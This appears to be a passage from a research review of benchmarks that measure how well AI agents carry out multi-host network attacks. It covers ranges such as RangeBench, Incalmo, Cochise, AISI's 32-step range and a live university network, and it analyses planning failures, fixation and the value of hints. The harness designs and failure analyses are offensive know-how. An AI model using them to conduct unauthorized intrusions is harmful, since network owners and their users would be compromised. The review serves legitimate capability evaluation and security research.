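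PACEbench gradually removes the presumption that every target is vulnerable. It starts with 17 tasks that each involve a single flaw, then mixes vulnerable hosts with fully patched ones, and finally adds networks where some hosts are reachable only through others. Seven models from 2025 or earlier had some success with single flaws and did much worse with several hosts. Those models are now old, but the design is still useful because the vulnerable hosts in the mixed networks follow the same specification as those in the single-flaw tasks.

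Many hosts also start out hidden. An agent can reach the deeper parts of a network only from a host it already controls, so its options grow as the attack succeeds. Each new host adds files, services and neighbouring hosts to explore, while earlier leads stay open.

Information from one host may matter only much later. One path in AgentCyberRange, which none of the agents completed, starts with breaking into a company wiki. The wiki holds login details for a code repository, and the code there reveals an unknown flaw in a third application. The agents broke into the wiki, which would have counted as success on a single target, but they didn't search it systematically. PentestGPT v2 also failed here, despite its tree search and its database of findings. On another network, GPT-5.5 found an administrator's password in a database and used it to get into the next segment, so agents can make such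 connections, but not reliably.

Finally, the agent gets no signal that it is on the intended path. A flag confirms that a puzzle is solved, but a newly captured host may be a step towards the goal or a dead end.

Attacks on networks are longer than attacks on single targets. Deng and colleagues report that PentestGPT v2, using GPT-5.2 with thinking mode on, needed a median of 12 model calls and $0.18 for a web puzzle. A single machine took 87 calls and cost $4.20, and the five-host GOAD network took 234 calls and cost $28.50.

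### How small failure rates compound

Suppose an attack has $k$ steps and needs all of them. If each try at a step succeeds with probability $p$, and the agent gets $m$ independent tries per step, the whole attack succeeds with probability:

$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^m\right)^k$$

One attack chain that AISI uses in its tests has 32 steps. If an agent has a 90% chance of success per try and gets one try at each step, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. A second try at each step raises the success rate per step to 99% and the success rate for the whole attack to about 72%. An agent that recovers well from failure can therefore do far better on a long attack than one that doesn't, even if both are equally good at each first try.

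Real retries aren't independent, however. If the agent failed because it didn't know a technique, it still won't know it the second time. It may also repeat the same idea with small changes, or its first try may have locked an account it needs for the second. Suppose that retrying can't fix half of all failures, for reasons like these, and that a second try fixes the other half. Each step then succeeds 95% of the time and the whole attack only 19% of the time, no matter how many retries the agent gets.

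In AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5 completed an average of 31.7% of the network tasks per run, and 43.9% in at least one of three runs. If every task had the same chance of success and the runs were independent, three runs would together have completed 68%. The agent could evidently complete some tasks and not others. Each of these runs started fresh, and retries within one run are probably even more alike, because the agent can still see its earlier reasoning.

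Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* gives two examples of why retries fail. In one challenge, the flag was in an openly accessible folder, and the agents searched for it with word lists they had written themselves. Runs whose list lacked the folder's name failed. Retrying with the same list would never have helped, but a fresh run could produce a list that included the name. In the other challenge, the agents had to look for leaked passwords in public code repositories. No agent thought of this in any run, so more attempts would probably have helped little.

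A fresh attempt can still lead to a different approach. On one AgentCyberRange host, GPT-5.5 failed with a ready-made exploit in one run but wrote its own in another and got in. The formula also underestimates the chance of success on networks that offer another route around a failed step.

### Thinking mode on puzzles, machines and a network

Deng and colleagues' comparison of thinking modes is the most direct evidence on whether extended reasoning helps as much on a network as on a single target. They ran five harnesses with three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with thinking off and on, which gave 15 pairs of results for each kind of target. Thinking raised the score in all 15 pairs on both the web puzzles and the single machines. On the GOAD network, it raised the score in only seven pairs, and never by more than one host. The table shows the number of GOAD hosts taken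 over with thinking off and on.

| Harness | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| AutoPT | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| PentestAgent | 1 → 2 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| VulnBot | 2 → 2 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 |
| PentestGPT v2 | 3 → 4 | 3 → 4 | 3 → 3 |

One could easily conclude that the benefit of thinking fades as attacks get longer. The averages across the 15 pairs don't support that:

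| | Web puzzles (104) | Machines (13) | GOAD hosts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that improved | 15 | 15 | 7 |
| Average with thinking off | 52.3% | 57.4% | 29.3% |
| Average with thinking on | 59.7% | 66.7% | 38.7% |
| Gain in percentage points | 7.5 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Gain relative to thinking off | 14% | 16% | 32% |

The average gain was as large on the network as on the single machines, and about twice as large relative to the network's lower starting point. Fewer pairs improved on the network because each host is a fifth of the scale. A gain of 9 points is about half a host. Since an agent can't take over half a host, one would expect roughly half of the pairs to gain one host and the rest to stay level, which is almost exactly what happened.

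The table doesn't prove that the benefit persists either. The network result rests on seven extra hosts, and the 15 pairs all attack the same five hosts. If thinking brought just one particular host within reach, that host could account for several of the seven gains. Results also vary between trials by about one machine in either direction on the 13 machines, and Deng and colleagues don't report the variation for GOAD as a whole. The caption calls the numbers averages of three trials, but the text says the machine and host counts are the best of three, so it's unclear which they are.

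Thinking raised the score in seven of the 45 comparisons and lowered it in none. If the pairs were independent, seven changes would all go the same way by chance about one time in 64. Thinking therefore likely helps somewhat on the network, but the data can't show whether it helps more or less than on a single target. Besides being larger than the web puzzles, GOAD is a Windows network, which takes different techniques to attack.

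The choice of harness made a bigger difference than thinking did. With thinking off, PentestGPT v2 compromised three GOAD hosts with every model, while none of the four older harnesses compromised more than two, even with thinking on. PentestGPT v2 never compromised the fifth host, where it identified the right attack but couldn't carry it out because of token limits. Longer thoughts also use up tokens, so more thinking could easily have made this problem worse.

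### The same attack in networks of different sizes

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to changing only the surroundings of an attack. Agents attacked 257 vulnerable programs and succeeded against 239. For each success, the system recorded the access the attack required and the access it gave. It then linked attacks that fitted together into chains of three hosts, each deeper in the network than the last. The team kept only the networks that an agent with working instructions could complete.

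The resulting benchmark, RangeBench, places each of 287 different attack chains in four networks that differ only in the hosts around the chain, for a total of 1,148 networks. Four models attacked every network without the instructions, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. In the main test, the researchers told the agents which services to attack, which published flaws those services had and which login details the agents would need.

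| Model | Took over the first host | Took over all three | Share of first successes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

Between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that captured the first host failed later, which Jiang and colleagues call a "sustained-compromise gap". These runs had two more hosts on which they could fail, so the gap doesn't show that agents get worse as they go deeper. Kimi-K3 completed 75.5% of the runs in which it captured the first host. That implies an average success rate of about 87% on each of the two later hosts (0.87 × 0.87 is about 0.755), compared with 73.8% on the first. The same calculation gives 81% for GLM-5.2, 79% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 73% for GPT-5.6-Luna, all higher than their rates on the first host.

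Selection probably explains much of this, because runs in which the model refused the task or gave up at once count as failures on the first host and never reach the second. The rates therefore don't show that later hosts are easier, nor do they show a decline beyond ordinary compounding. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the difficulty of the later flaws from the difficulty of keeping track of a long attack. To do so, they would have to start some agents further along the chain with the necessary access already in place.

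The size of the network had a steadier effect:

| Model | About 7 nodes | About 12 | About 31 | About 50 | Increase in tool calls, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.9% | 50.2% | 70% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 36.0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 37.6% | 34.1% | 30.6% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 29.0% | 25.8% | 22.5% | 19.2% | 51% |

The models' success rates fell by 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points from the smallest network to the largest. That drop was about a sixth of Kimi-K3's success rate on the smallest network and about a third of GPT-5.6-Luna's.

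Each model had only one run per network, and the researchers' 95% bounds on the loss extend 16 points in either direction, so they include zero. The researchers deliberately made these bounds cautious by assuming the greatest possible variation between chains. But all four models did worse with every increase in size, so the effect is probably real.

The one-hour limit may explain part of the drop in scores. In the largest networks, the median run lasted 57 minutes for Kimi-K3, 60 for GLM-5.2 and 64 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, including some overhead, so many of their runs must have approached or reached the limit. With two hours, these models might have lost fewer points. GPT-5.6-Luna lost almost as many points, even though its median run there took only 35 minutes and 106 tool calls. It may have stopped too early, but the researchers don't break down how its runs ended.

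The loss would probably be larger in a real attack, because these agents already knew which services to attack and could in principle have ignored the extra hosts.

### Finding a target and carrying out the attack

Jiang and colleagues also tested the models with less information. The table gives the share of networks in which the agent took over all three hosts.

| Model | Entry address and goal only | With a map of the network | With services, flaws and login details as well |
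|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The map improved results by two to five points, and naming the services and flaws added another 17 to 36. An agent can know that 50 hosts exist and how they connect without knowing which three matter. In many networks, then, the agents could carry out the whole attack but couldn't identify the targets on their own.

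Agents often fail even when they know their targets, and for weaker models this may be a bigger obstacle than finding the targets. With the least information, Kimi-K3 failed in about 85% of the networks. Extra information that identified the targets lowered its failure rate by roughly 40 percentage points, to 44%. The same information lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's failure rate by only 19 points, from 95.5%. Because GPT-5.6-Luna couldn't complete most of the attacks even when it knew the targets, a better search for them would have helped it little.

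These figures probably overstate the value of knowing where to look. The third level of information also includes login details, which the agent would otherwise have to find on the hosts it captured. Because the flaws are public, their names may also help a model recall a published exploit. Adding the services, the login details and the names of the flaws one at a time would show how much each contributes.

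In AgentCyberRange, similar hints raised GPT-5.5's score on networks from 31.7% to 46.3%. Again, a map alone helped several agents only a little, and hints about specific flaws and weaknesses helped more. The relative gain was much smaller than in RangeBench, perhaps because GPT-5.5 found more of the targets without hints, or because AgentCyberRange gives credit for partial progress through a network.

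Hints helped just as much on single web applications, where GPT-5.5's score rose from 16.1% to 33.0%. Most agents gained substantially, by as much as 21.8 points, when told which pages were vulnerable, and gained less from also being told the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the start page but only 11% of those six away. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents failed mostly because they hadn't explored enough of the application.

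A large application can therefore pose much the same search problem as a network, even though it is a single target. The amount an agent has to search may matter more than the number of hosts. Extended reasoning could help by producing better guesses about where to look, but neither benchmark compared the same model with and without it.

### Many targets at once

Wiz Research and Irregular built ten web challenges based on real security incidents and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them in two ways. When agents received one website at a time, every model solved the same nine challenges. When agents received only the domain that hosted all the challenges and were asked to find weaknesses anywhere on it, they often found several flags in one run but no longer solved all nine challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

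Wiz Research and Irregular report that the agents jumped between websites, tested for superficial problems and seldom followed up a promising lead, while a human tester narrowed the search as interesting signs appeared. The agents' behavior is the opposite of premature commitment and resembles the reconnaissance without an attack that Deng and colleagues found in some of their transcripts.

Poor priorities may not explain the whole increase in cost. In the single-website test, money spent on the tenth challenge, which no agent solved, doesn't count towards the cost of the other nine. In the wide test, an agent could waste effort on that challenge's website while looking for the other flags, which would raise the cost per success even if it chose its targets sensibly. The team doesn't publish how many challenges the agents solved in the wide test, so it's hard to say how much performance fell.

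*CTFExplorer* presents 40 vulnerable web services at once, all taken from existing competitions and practice sites. Gemini 3 Pro found 11 correct flags, and the other five models found between five and eight. The study's main results include no test of the same puzzles one at a time, so the difficulty of the puzzles alone could explain the low scores.

Its harness also removes much of the choice that the benchmark is meant to test. An initial scan lists the services, and the harness then sends a separate team of agents, with its own budget, to each one. An agent has to decide how to attack its service and when to give up, but it doesn't have to choose among 40 services. This approach works for services that are visible from the start, and it could presumably have prevented some of the scattered effort in Wiz Research and Irregular's wide test.

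It is harder to tell how much of the difficulty comes from hidden services. CTFExplorer includes two small networks, with five flags in total, in which some services become reachable only after the agent has broken into a public one. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro found two flags each, and the other four models found one each. All six models made progress on the public services but rarely got through the later stages.

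A starting point can also mislead an agent. Wiz Research and Irregular describe a real security incident in which they gave an agent three directories that an earlier scan had found on a server. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, nearly all aimed at those directories, and found nothing. A human investigator who had watched the agent fail ran a much broader scan with a far longer word list and found an exposed administration page in about five minutes. Those advantages make the comparison uneven, but the agent could have widened its search at any point and instead kept looking for a sophisticated flaw in the directories it had been given.

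## Results on full network ranges and live networks

In early tests on full networks, agents also spent much of their effort on irrelevant commands. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) tested several agents on ten simulated networks and compared their logs with reference solutions. The best agent was a simple harness in which the model writes its own commands. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of those commands were irrelevant to the attack, such as guessing passwords or attacking services that had no weakness. The measure is harsh because it also counts reasonable tests of services that turn out to be secure as irrelevant.

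Other agents gave up quickly. One agent running Claude Sonnet 4 used nine commands to discover the web servers, tried three unrelated exploits and stopped. PentestGPT never ran more than six commands. Singer and colleagues also attribute failures to cluttered histories. In one run of 108 commands, the output of a single command made up about a fifth of the history, though the whole history was only 54,000 tokens, well within what the model could process.

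### Fewer and larger actions

Incalmo, Singer and colleagues' own system, lets the model choose among five high-level actions: scan a network, move to another host, gain higher permissions, search a host for information, and copy data out. Ordinary programs carry out each action, using a library of known exploits. The model can also query a database of findings and an attack graph.

The full benchmark, MHBench, has 40 networks of 22 to 50 hosts. Each system had five attempts at every network, with up to 75 minutes per attempt. Both systems in the table used Claude Sonnet 4. A goal is a key host or a set of sensitive data.

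| Result | Incalmo | Simple harness |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with a goal reached in at least one attempt | 37 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Networks with a goal reached in all five attempts | 28 | 0 |
| Networks with every goal reached across the five attempts | 9 | 0 |

In further tests on the original ten networks, the researchers changed parts of Incalmo to see where the gain came from. Without access to the database and the attack graph, Incalmo succeeded on one to five fewer networks, depending on the model. When the researchers instead replaced the five large actions with 19 small ready-made ones, such as reading a file, none of the ten models succeeded on any network. The small actions mirrored those the programs used, so faulty commands can't fully explain the failure. Choosing and ordering many small steps was apparently too hard for the models, and one large action replaces a series of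 those choices.

Incalmo's success is weak evidence that the models could plan a long attack, because when a model asks to move to another host, a program consults the attack graph and picks the exploit. Singer and colleagues also built the test networks and the exploit library. With this much help, the choice of model made little difference. Ten models, including the small conventional model GPT-4o mini, each succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. OpenAI's reasoning models are missing from the comparison because the company's safeguards blocked them from carrying out attacks.

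One log contains a clear recovery from a dead end. On a network modelled on the 2017 break-in at the credit agency Equifax, the model took over a web server but could get no further from it. It then took over another web server, found login details there and used them to reach the databases. Backtracking was easy because trying the alternative took only one action.

In other runs, the model reached one goal and stopped, although it could have used the attack graph to find further paths. The three unsolved networks required a scan from outside and another from a captured host inside. Singer and colleagues think the models didn't understand that a scan from a different place can reveal different services. An agent with this misconception would treat the first scan as complete and never form a hypothesis about the hidden services.

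### Cochise in 2025 and 2026

Cochise leaves far more decisions to the model, which can run any command from a Linux machine inside the network. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) used the reasoning model o1 to plan and the conventional model GPT-4o to carry out the tasks. The planner kept a written list of tasks and findings. GPT-4o had up to ten rounds for each task and started each one with an empty memory.

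In six two-hour runs on the GOAD network, Cochise took over an average of 1.8 user accounts and always at least one. But the planner got stuck on a single task at least once in every run. Happe and Cito define getting stuck as issuing the same task more than about five times in a row. For example, the planner kept trying to crack strong passwords instead of following other leads. An average of 6.5 leads were still open when time ran out. Cochise took over one account in each of the two runs with the most planning rounds, 61 and 66, but three in each of the runs with 36 and 48 rounds.

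Using a reasoning model as the planner evidently doesn't prevent fixation, though GPT-4o, which carried out the planner's tasks, may have caused some of it. About 36% of GPT-4o's commands were invalid, and 94% of its attempts to use one password-cracking tool failed because the hash was badly formatted. When a task fails because of a bad command, reissuing it is reasonable. The planner also sometimes assigned GPT-4o a hash to crack without including the hash itself, so GPT-4o had to search the machine for a copy or capture it again.

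o1 was able to postpone work and return to it. It spread out its password guesses to avoid locking accounts, as the prompt had instructed, and when an account did lock, it usually scheduled another try for later. Happe and Cito therefore suggest forcing the planner to switch after a fixed number of rounds on one lead. Such a rule would probably have freed time for the 6.5 open leads, but it could also make the agent abandon the correct path, as PentestGPT v2 did on PlayerTwo.

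In an early trial, Happe and Cito used GPT-4o instead of o1 to update the plan, and the agent could no longer complete multi-step attacks. This is a rare direct comparison of a reasoning model and a conventional model as planners of network attacks. However, they don't report how many runs they did, and the two models differ in more than their reasoning training.

A year later, *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) tested a newer version of the harness on GOAD with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model took over at least one of the network's three domains in all five of its runs, and all three domains in three of them. Opus 4.7 gained about 38 accounts per hour and Gemini 3 Flash about 16, compared with roughly one per hour in 2025. Taking over whole domains is a large advance, but the account rates exaggerate the improvement, because an agent that controls a domain's central server can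 copy the credentials of all the domain's users at once.

Part of the gain may come from changes to the harness, which now stores findings separately from the plan, or from models having learned GOAD's published solutions. In 2025, Happe and Cito looked for attacks in which the model used a known password without first discovering it and found none, but the 2026 paper describes no such check. Happe and Cito now consider GOAD too easy to measure much further progress. It is a flat network, with no internal barriers between hosts, and its weaknesses resemble those of a badly maintained small company.

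### Two agents on a national exercise network

Cochise did much worse on the network of a 2025 Singaporean cyber-defence exercise. The trial in *AEGIS* used 46 hosts in four separate compartments, so an agent had to break from one into the next. It compared Cochise with OpenHands, a general coding agent, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent had three runs, which infrastructure problems ended after 2 to 5.5 hours.

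Both agents mapped hosts and services successfully, but neither achieved lateral movement. Cochise never broke into a host. OpenHands did so in every run, then struggled to keep its connection. The researchers compared the agents' decisions with what they thought a skilled tester would have done, and found three differences:

- Testing: Cochise rejected exploits because a version number didn't match, when a quick test would have settled the question.
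- Breadth: Cochise kept examining minor flaws on the web server and didn't look for better openings on other hosts. OpenHands scanned only one internal subnet.
- Preparation: OpenHands lost its connection eight times in total. Each time, it repeated the same exploit and went straight back to exploring, without first setting up a more stable connection.

The agents kept track of earlier findings throughout their scouting, so forgetting doesn't seem to have caused these failures. The researchers blame poor judgement about when to test, how widely to look and which risks to prepare for.

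Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison put Cochise at a disadvantage. Its developers built it for attackers already inside a Windows network, and here it failed to get in. The researchers also report that none of the flaws Cochise identified were exploitable on the target, so testing them would have helped only by ruling them out sooner. The team judged skilled behaviour by its own standard, and no human tester attacked the network under the same conditions.

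### AISI's 32-step range

The strongest published results in this group come from AISI's "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It couldn't finish "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

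AISI then tested a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 between versions of the first model could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The first completion of "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of improvement.

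The first version averaged 22 steps per run, or roughly 220 steps over ten runs. The three complete runs account for 96 of these, leaving an average of about 18 for each of the seven failed runs. If the steps had to be done in order and were all equally hard, a model that finished 30% of its runs would average only about 12 steps in its failed runs. The failures therefore probably clustered at a few hard steps around or beyond the middle of the attack.

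### Near-perfect scores on long single tasks

The same models do much better on AISI's longest single tasks, six of which would take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt under that limit, and the sixth on every attempt with no limit.

One might conclude that the models can handle long tasks but not networks. However, small failure rates compound over the range's 32 steps. If every step is equally likely to succeed, the success rate per step is the 32nd root of the completion rate:

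$$0.3^{1/32} \approx 0.963 \qquad\qquad 0.6^{1/32} \approx 0.984$$

Failure rates of 2% to 4% per step, which would hardly show on single tasks, could therefore account for the whole difference.

Human working time suggests a different answer. The range takes people about as long as two ten-hour tasks, so a model that succeeds at 98% of such tasks should finish both about 96% of the time. By that measure, the network seems to add difficulty of its own. But the measure is unreliable, because most of AISI's time estimates for single tasks come from experts' judgement, and AISI warns that some quick tasks are hard for models and some slow ones are easy.

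The tests also differ in content. The single tasks test skills such as reverse engineering in isolation, while the range requires the agent to link findings across hosts. The near-perfect scores on single tasks cover only six problems. The success rate was lower on AISI's expert-level CTF puzzles, where the first version of Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time with up to 50 million tokens. A fairer comparison would run the same model separately on each of the range's 32 steps, with the access and information that step requires.

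Larger token budgets helped on the range, as they did on single tasks, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens. AISI's figures also come from spring 2026 models, so they may understate what current models can do.

### A live university network

A live network has no set number of steps and no guaranteed path. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared agents with ten professionals on a university network of about 8,000 hosts. They built an agent called ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor model assigns tasks to any number of helper agents and a separate module checks their findings. They counted only the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run, to match the time the professionals had.

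The scoring system rewards weaknesses that are severe or technically difficult. The table shows the agents that reported anything, along with the professionals who had the highest and lowest scores.

| Participant | Findings reported | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
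| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS that used several models came second overall. Some of the other agents stopped very early. Codex, here OpenAI's coding agent running GPT-5, declared itself finished in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent in just under two hours. In *Reveree*, GPT-5 almost never gave up, so the model alone probably doesn't explain the early stopping. The agents may also have stopped because a live network gives no indication of how much remains to be found.

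Claude Code and another agent, MAPTA, refused the task. Incalmo stalled during reconnaissance and found nothing, which Lin and colleagues attributed to its rigid sequence of tasks. That structure had helped it a lot on its own benchmark, but its designers hadn't anticipated a network like this one.

The choice of harness mattered more on the university network than on puzzles. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the CyBench tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, but on the network it scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. Lin and colleagues say that ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge but improves planning and workflow. ARTEMIS also ran for much longer, which must have helped. Each agent had only one scored run, so chance could also account for some of the gap.

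### How ARTEMIS chose and dropped leads

When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately sent a helper to investigate while the supervisor continued. An average of 2.8 helpers worked at once, with a peak of eight. Committing early to a poor lead does less harm in this setup, because other helpers can pursue better ones. Investigating immediately also keeps leads from being forgotten. One of the best professionals noticed a vulnerable directory server and never went back to it, although others reported the same server.

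However, ARTEMIS often left a host too soon. Eight of the ten professionals found a weakness that allowed remote control of Windows machines through a web page. ARTEMIS found only minor configuration faults on the same system, reported them and moved on. It had trouble using graphical pages, but it also stopped investigating after a small finding. The strongest professionals were more likely to use a finding to investigate further.

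Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, to test whether it could have exploited them. Each attempt could last up to two hours. With high, medium or low levels of hints, the agent found the intended weakness in 7 of 12 attempts. With only general information or the host's name, it succeeded in 1 of 8. These counts come from the paper's table, which differs from the text on one of the successes, but the pattern is the same either way.

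Lin and colleagues conclude that difficulty recognising weaknesses limited ARTEMIS more than difficulty exploiting them. The hint test supports this, since the agent found each of the four weaknesses at least once. In the same test, attempts with more reports were less likely to find the intended weakness, probably because the agent left the host after finding and reporting something minor. A harness could require a helper to list the other plausible weaknesses on a host before leaving it.

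ARTEMIS also misread evidence. It reported that a website's default password had worked when its logins had failed, because the site sent it back to the login page with a status code that normally signals success. But it got past one dead end that stopped the professionals. Their browsers would not open an old server's administration page because its encryption was outdated. ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that could ignore the problem, and exploited the server. It probably succeeded more because of its choice of tool than because of better planning.

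### Dead ends and flaws that nobody planted

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* directly records how often an agent chose a bad path and failed to leave it, which neither ARTEMIS's reports nor AISI's step counts show. Irregular studied real attacks, turned the attackers' decisions into trees of possible actions, and built new private networks around them. The benchmark tests single actions, individual branches and complete attacks. For each run, it records failures such as taking the wrong branch, planning into a dead end and losing track of context.

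These categories are close to what a comparison of reasoning models would need, but Irregular's description of the benchmark includes no scores or failure counts. Irregular's undated post *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that no model tested by then had solved any of its scenario tests, which appear to be the same benchmark, although some recent models had solved most of its hard single tasks. AISI's results show the same contrast between ranges and single tasks, and the same cautions apply here.

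Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests agents on real systems, such as phones and databases, with no planted weaknesses. The agent receives a goal but no suggested path. In one test, it had to copy a file from a phone, starting from an app without special permissions. Models listed the parts of the phone that might have access to the file, narrowed them to a few candidates and examined the code of each. A human researcher would form and test hypotheses in a similar way.

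No one knows beforehand whether such a challenge has a solution. A run that ends without a result may reflect poor planning or a secure system, so counting failures would not separate the two. Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty in advance and gives credit for partial progress. For example, it installs an app with an unusual name on a phone that the model attacks through the browser. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably obtained information that the browser shouldn't reveal.

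Irregular reports that models have found previously unknown weaknesses and built some complete attacks, but its announcement gives no success rates. So far, most of the challenges it describes involve individual devices and programs. Irregular plans to add more, including attacks that move through several hosts.

### Networks without defenders

Almost none of these tests included anyone trying to stop the agent. Singer and colleagues left defenders out of their networks, and Happe and Cito list active defenders among the things a harder test should add to GOAD. AISI's ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The university network had real security systems, but its IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked.

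Irregular's designs are partial exceptions. CyScenarioBench includes monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. FrontierCyber keeps built-in protections such as isolation between apps, but the requirement to avoid detection is only a possible extension.

The absence of defenders affects what these results say about planning and recovery. Suppose each action succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed action leads to detection, which ends the attack, with probability $q$. An agent with no limit on its actions eventually succeeds with probability:

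$$P = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-q)}$$

On an undefended network, $q$ is zero and the agent always succeeds eventually, so better choices only save time and tokens. If $q$ is 1%, an agent whose actions each succeed 0.5% of the time has a 33% chance of overall success. Doubling the success rate per action to 1% raises that chance to 50%. Better choices therefore raise the chance of success on a defended network even when the agent has unlimited time.

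Extended reasoning could be more valuable under these conditions, because thinking doesn't trigger alarms on the target. Fixation would be more harmful, because repeated attempts are often easy to detect. Scores from undefended ranges may therefore overstate how well an agent would do against a real company and understate how much careful reasoning would help it. AISI plans to test this with ranges that have active monitoring and real-time incident response.

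There are also no counts of how the strongest models make decisions on these ranges. AISI's two posts report how many steps each model completed but don't classify the failed runs by premature commitment, fixation or premature termination. The *AEGIS* trial examined decisions, but only in six runs with an older model.

Happe and Cito have released logs that would make such a classification easier. Cochise records the purpose of every call to the model, such as choosing a task, and how many reasoning tokens the call used. Researchers could use the logs to check whether a model uses more reasoning tokens after a failed command, and whether it then changes its approach or repeats it.
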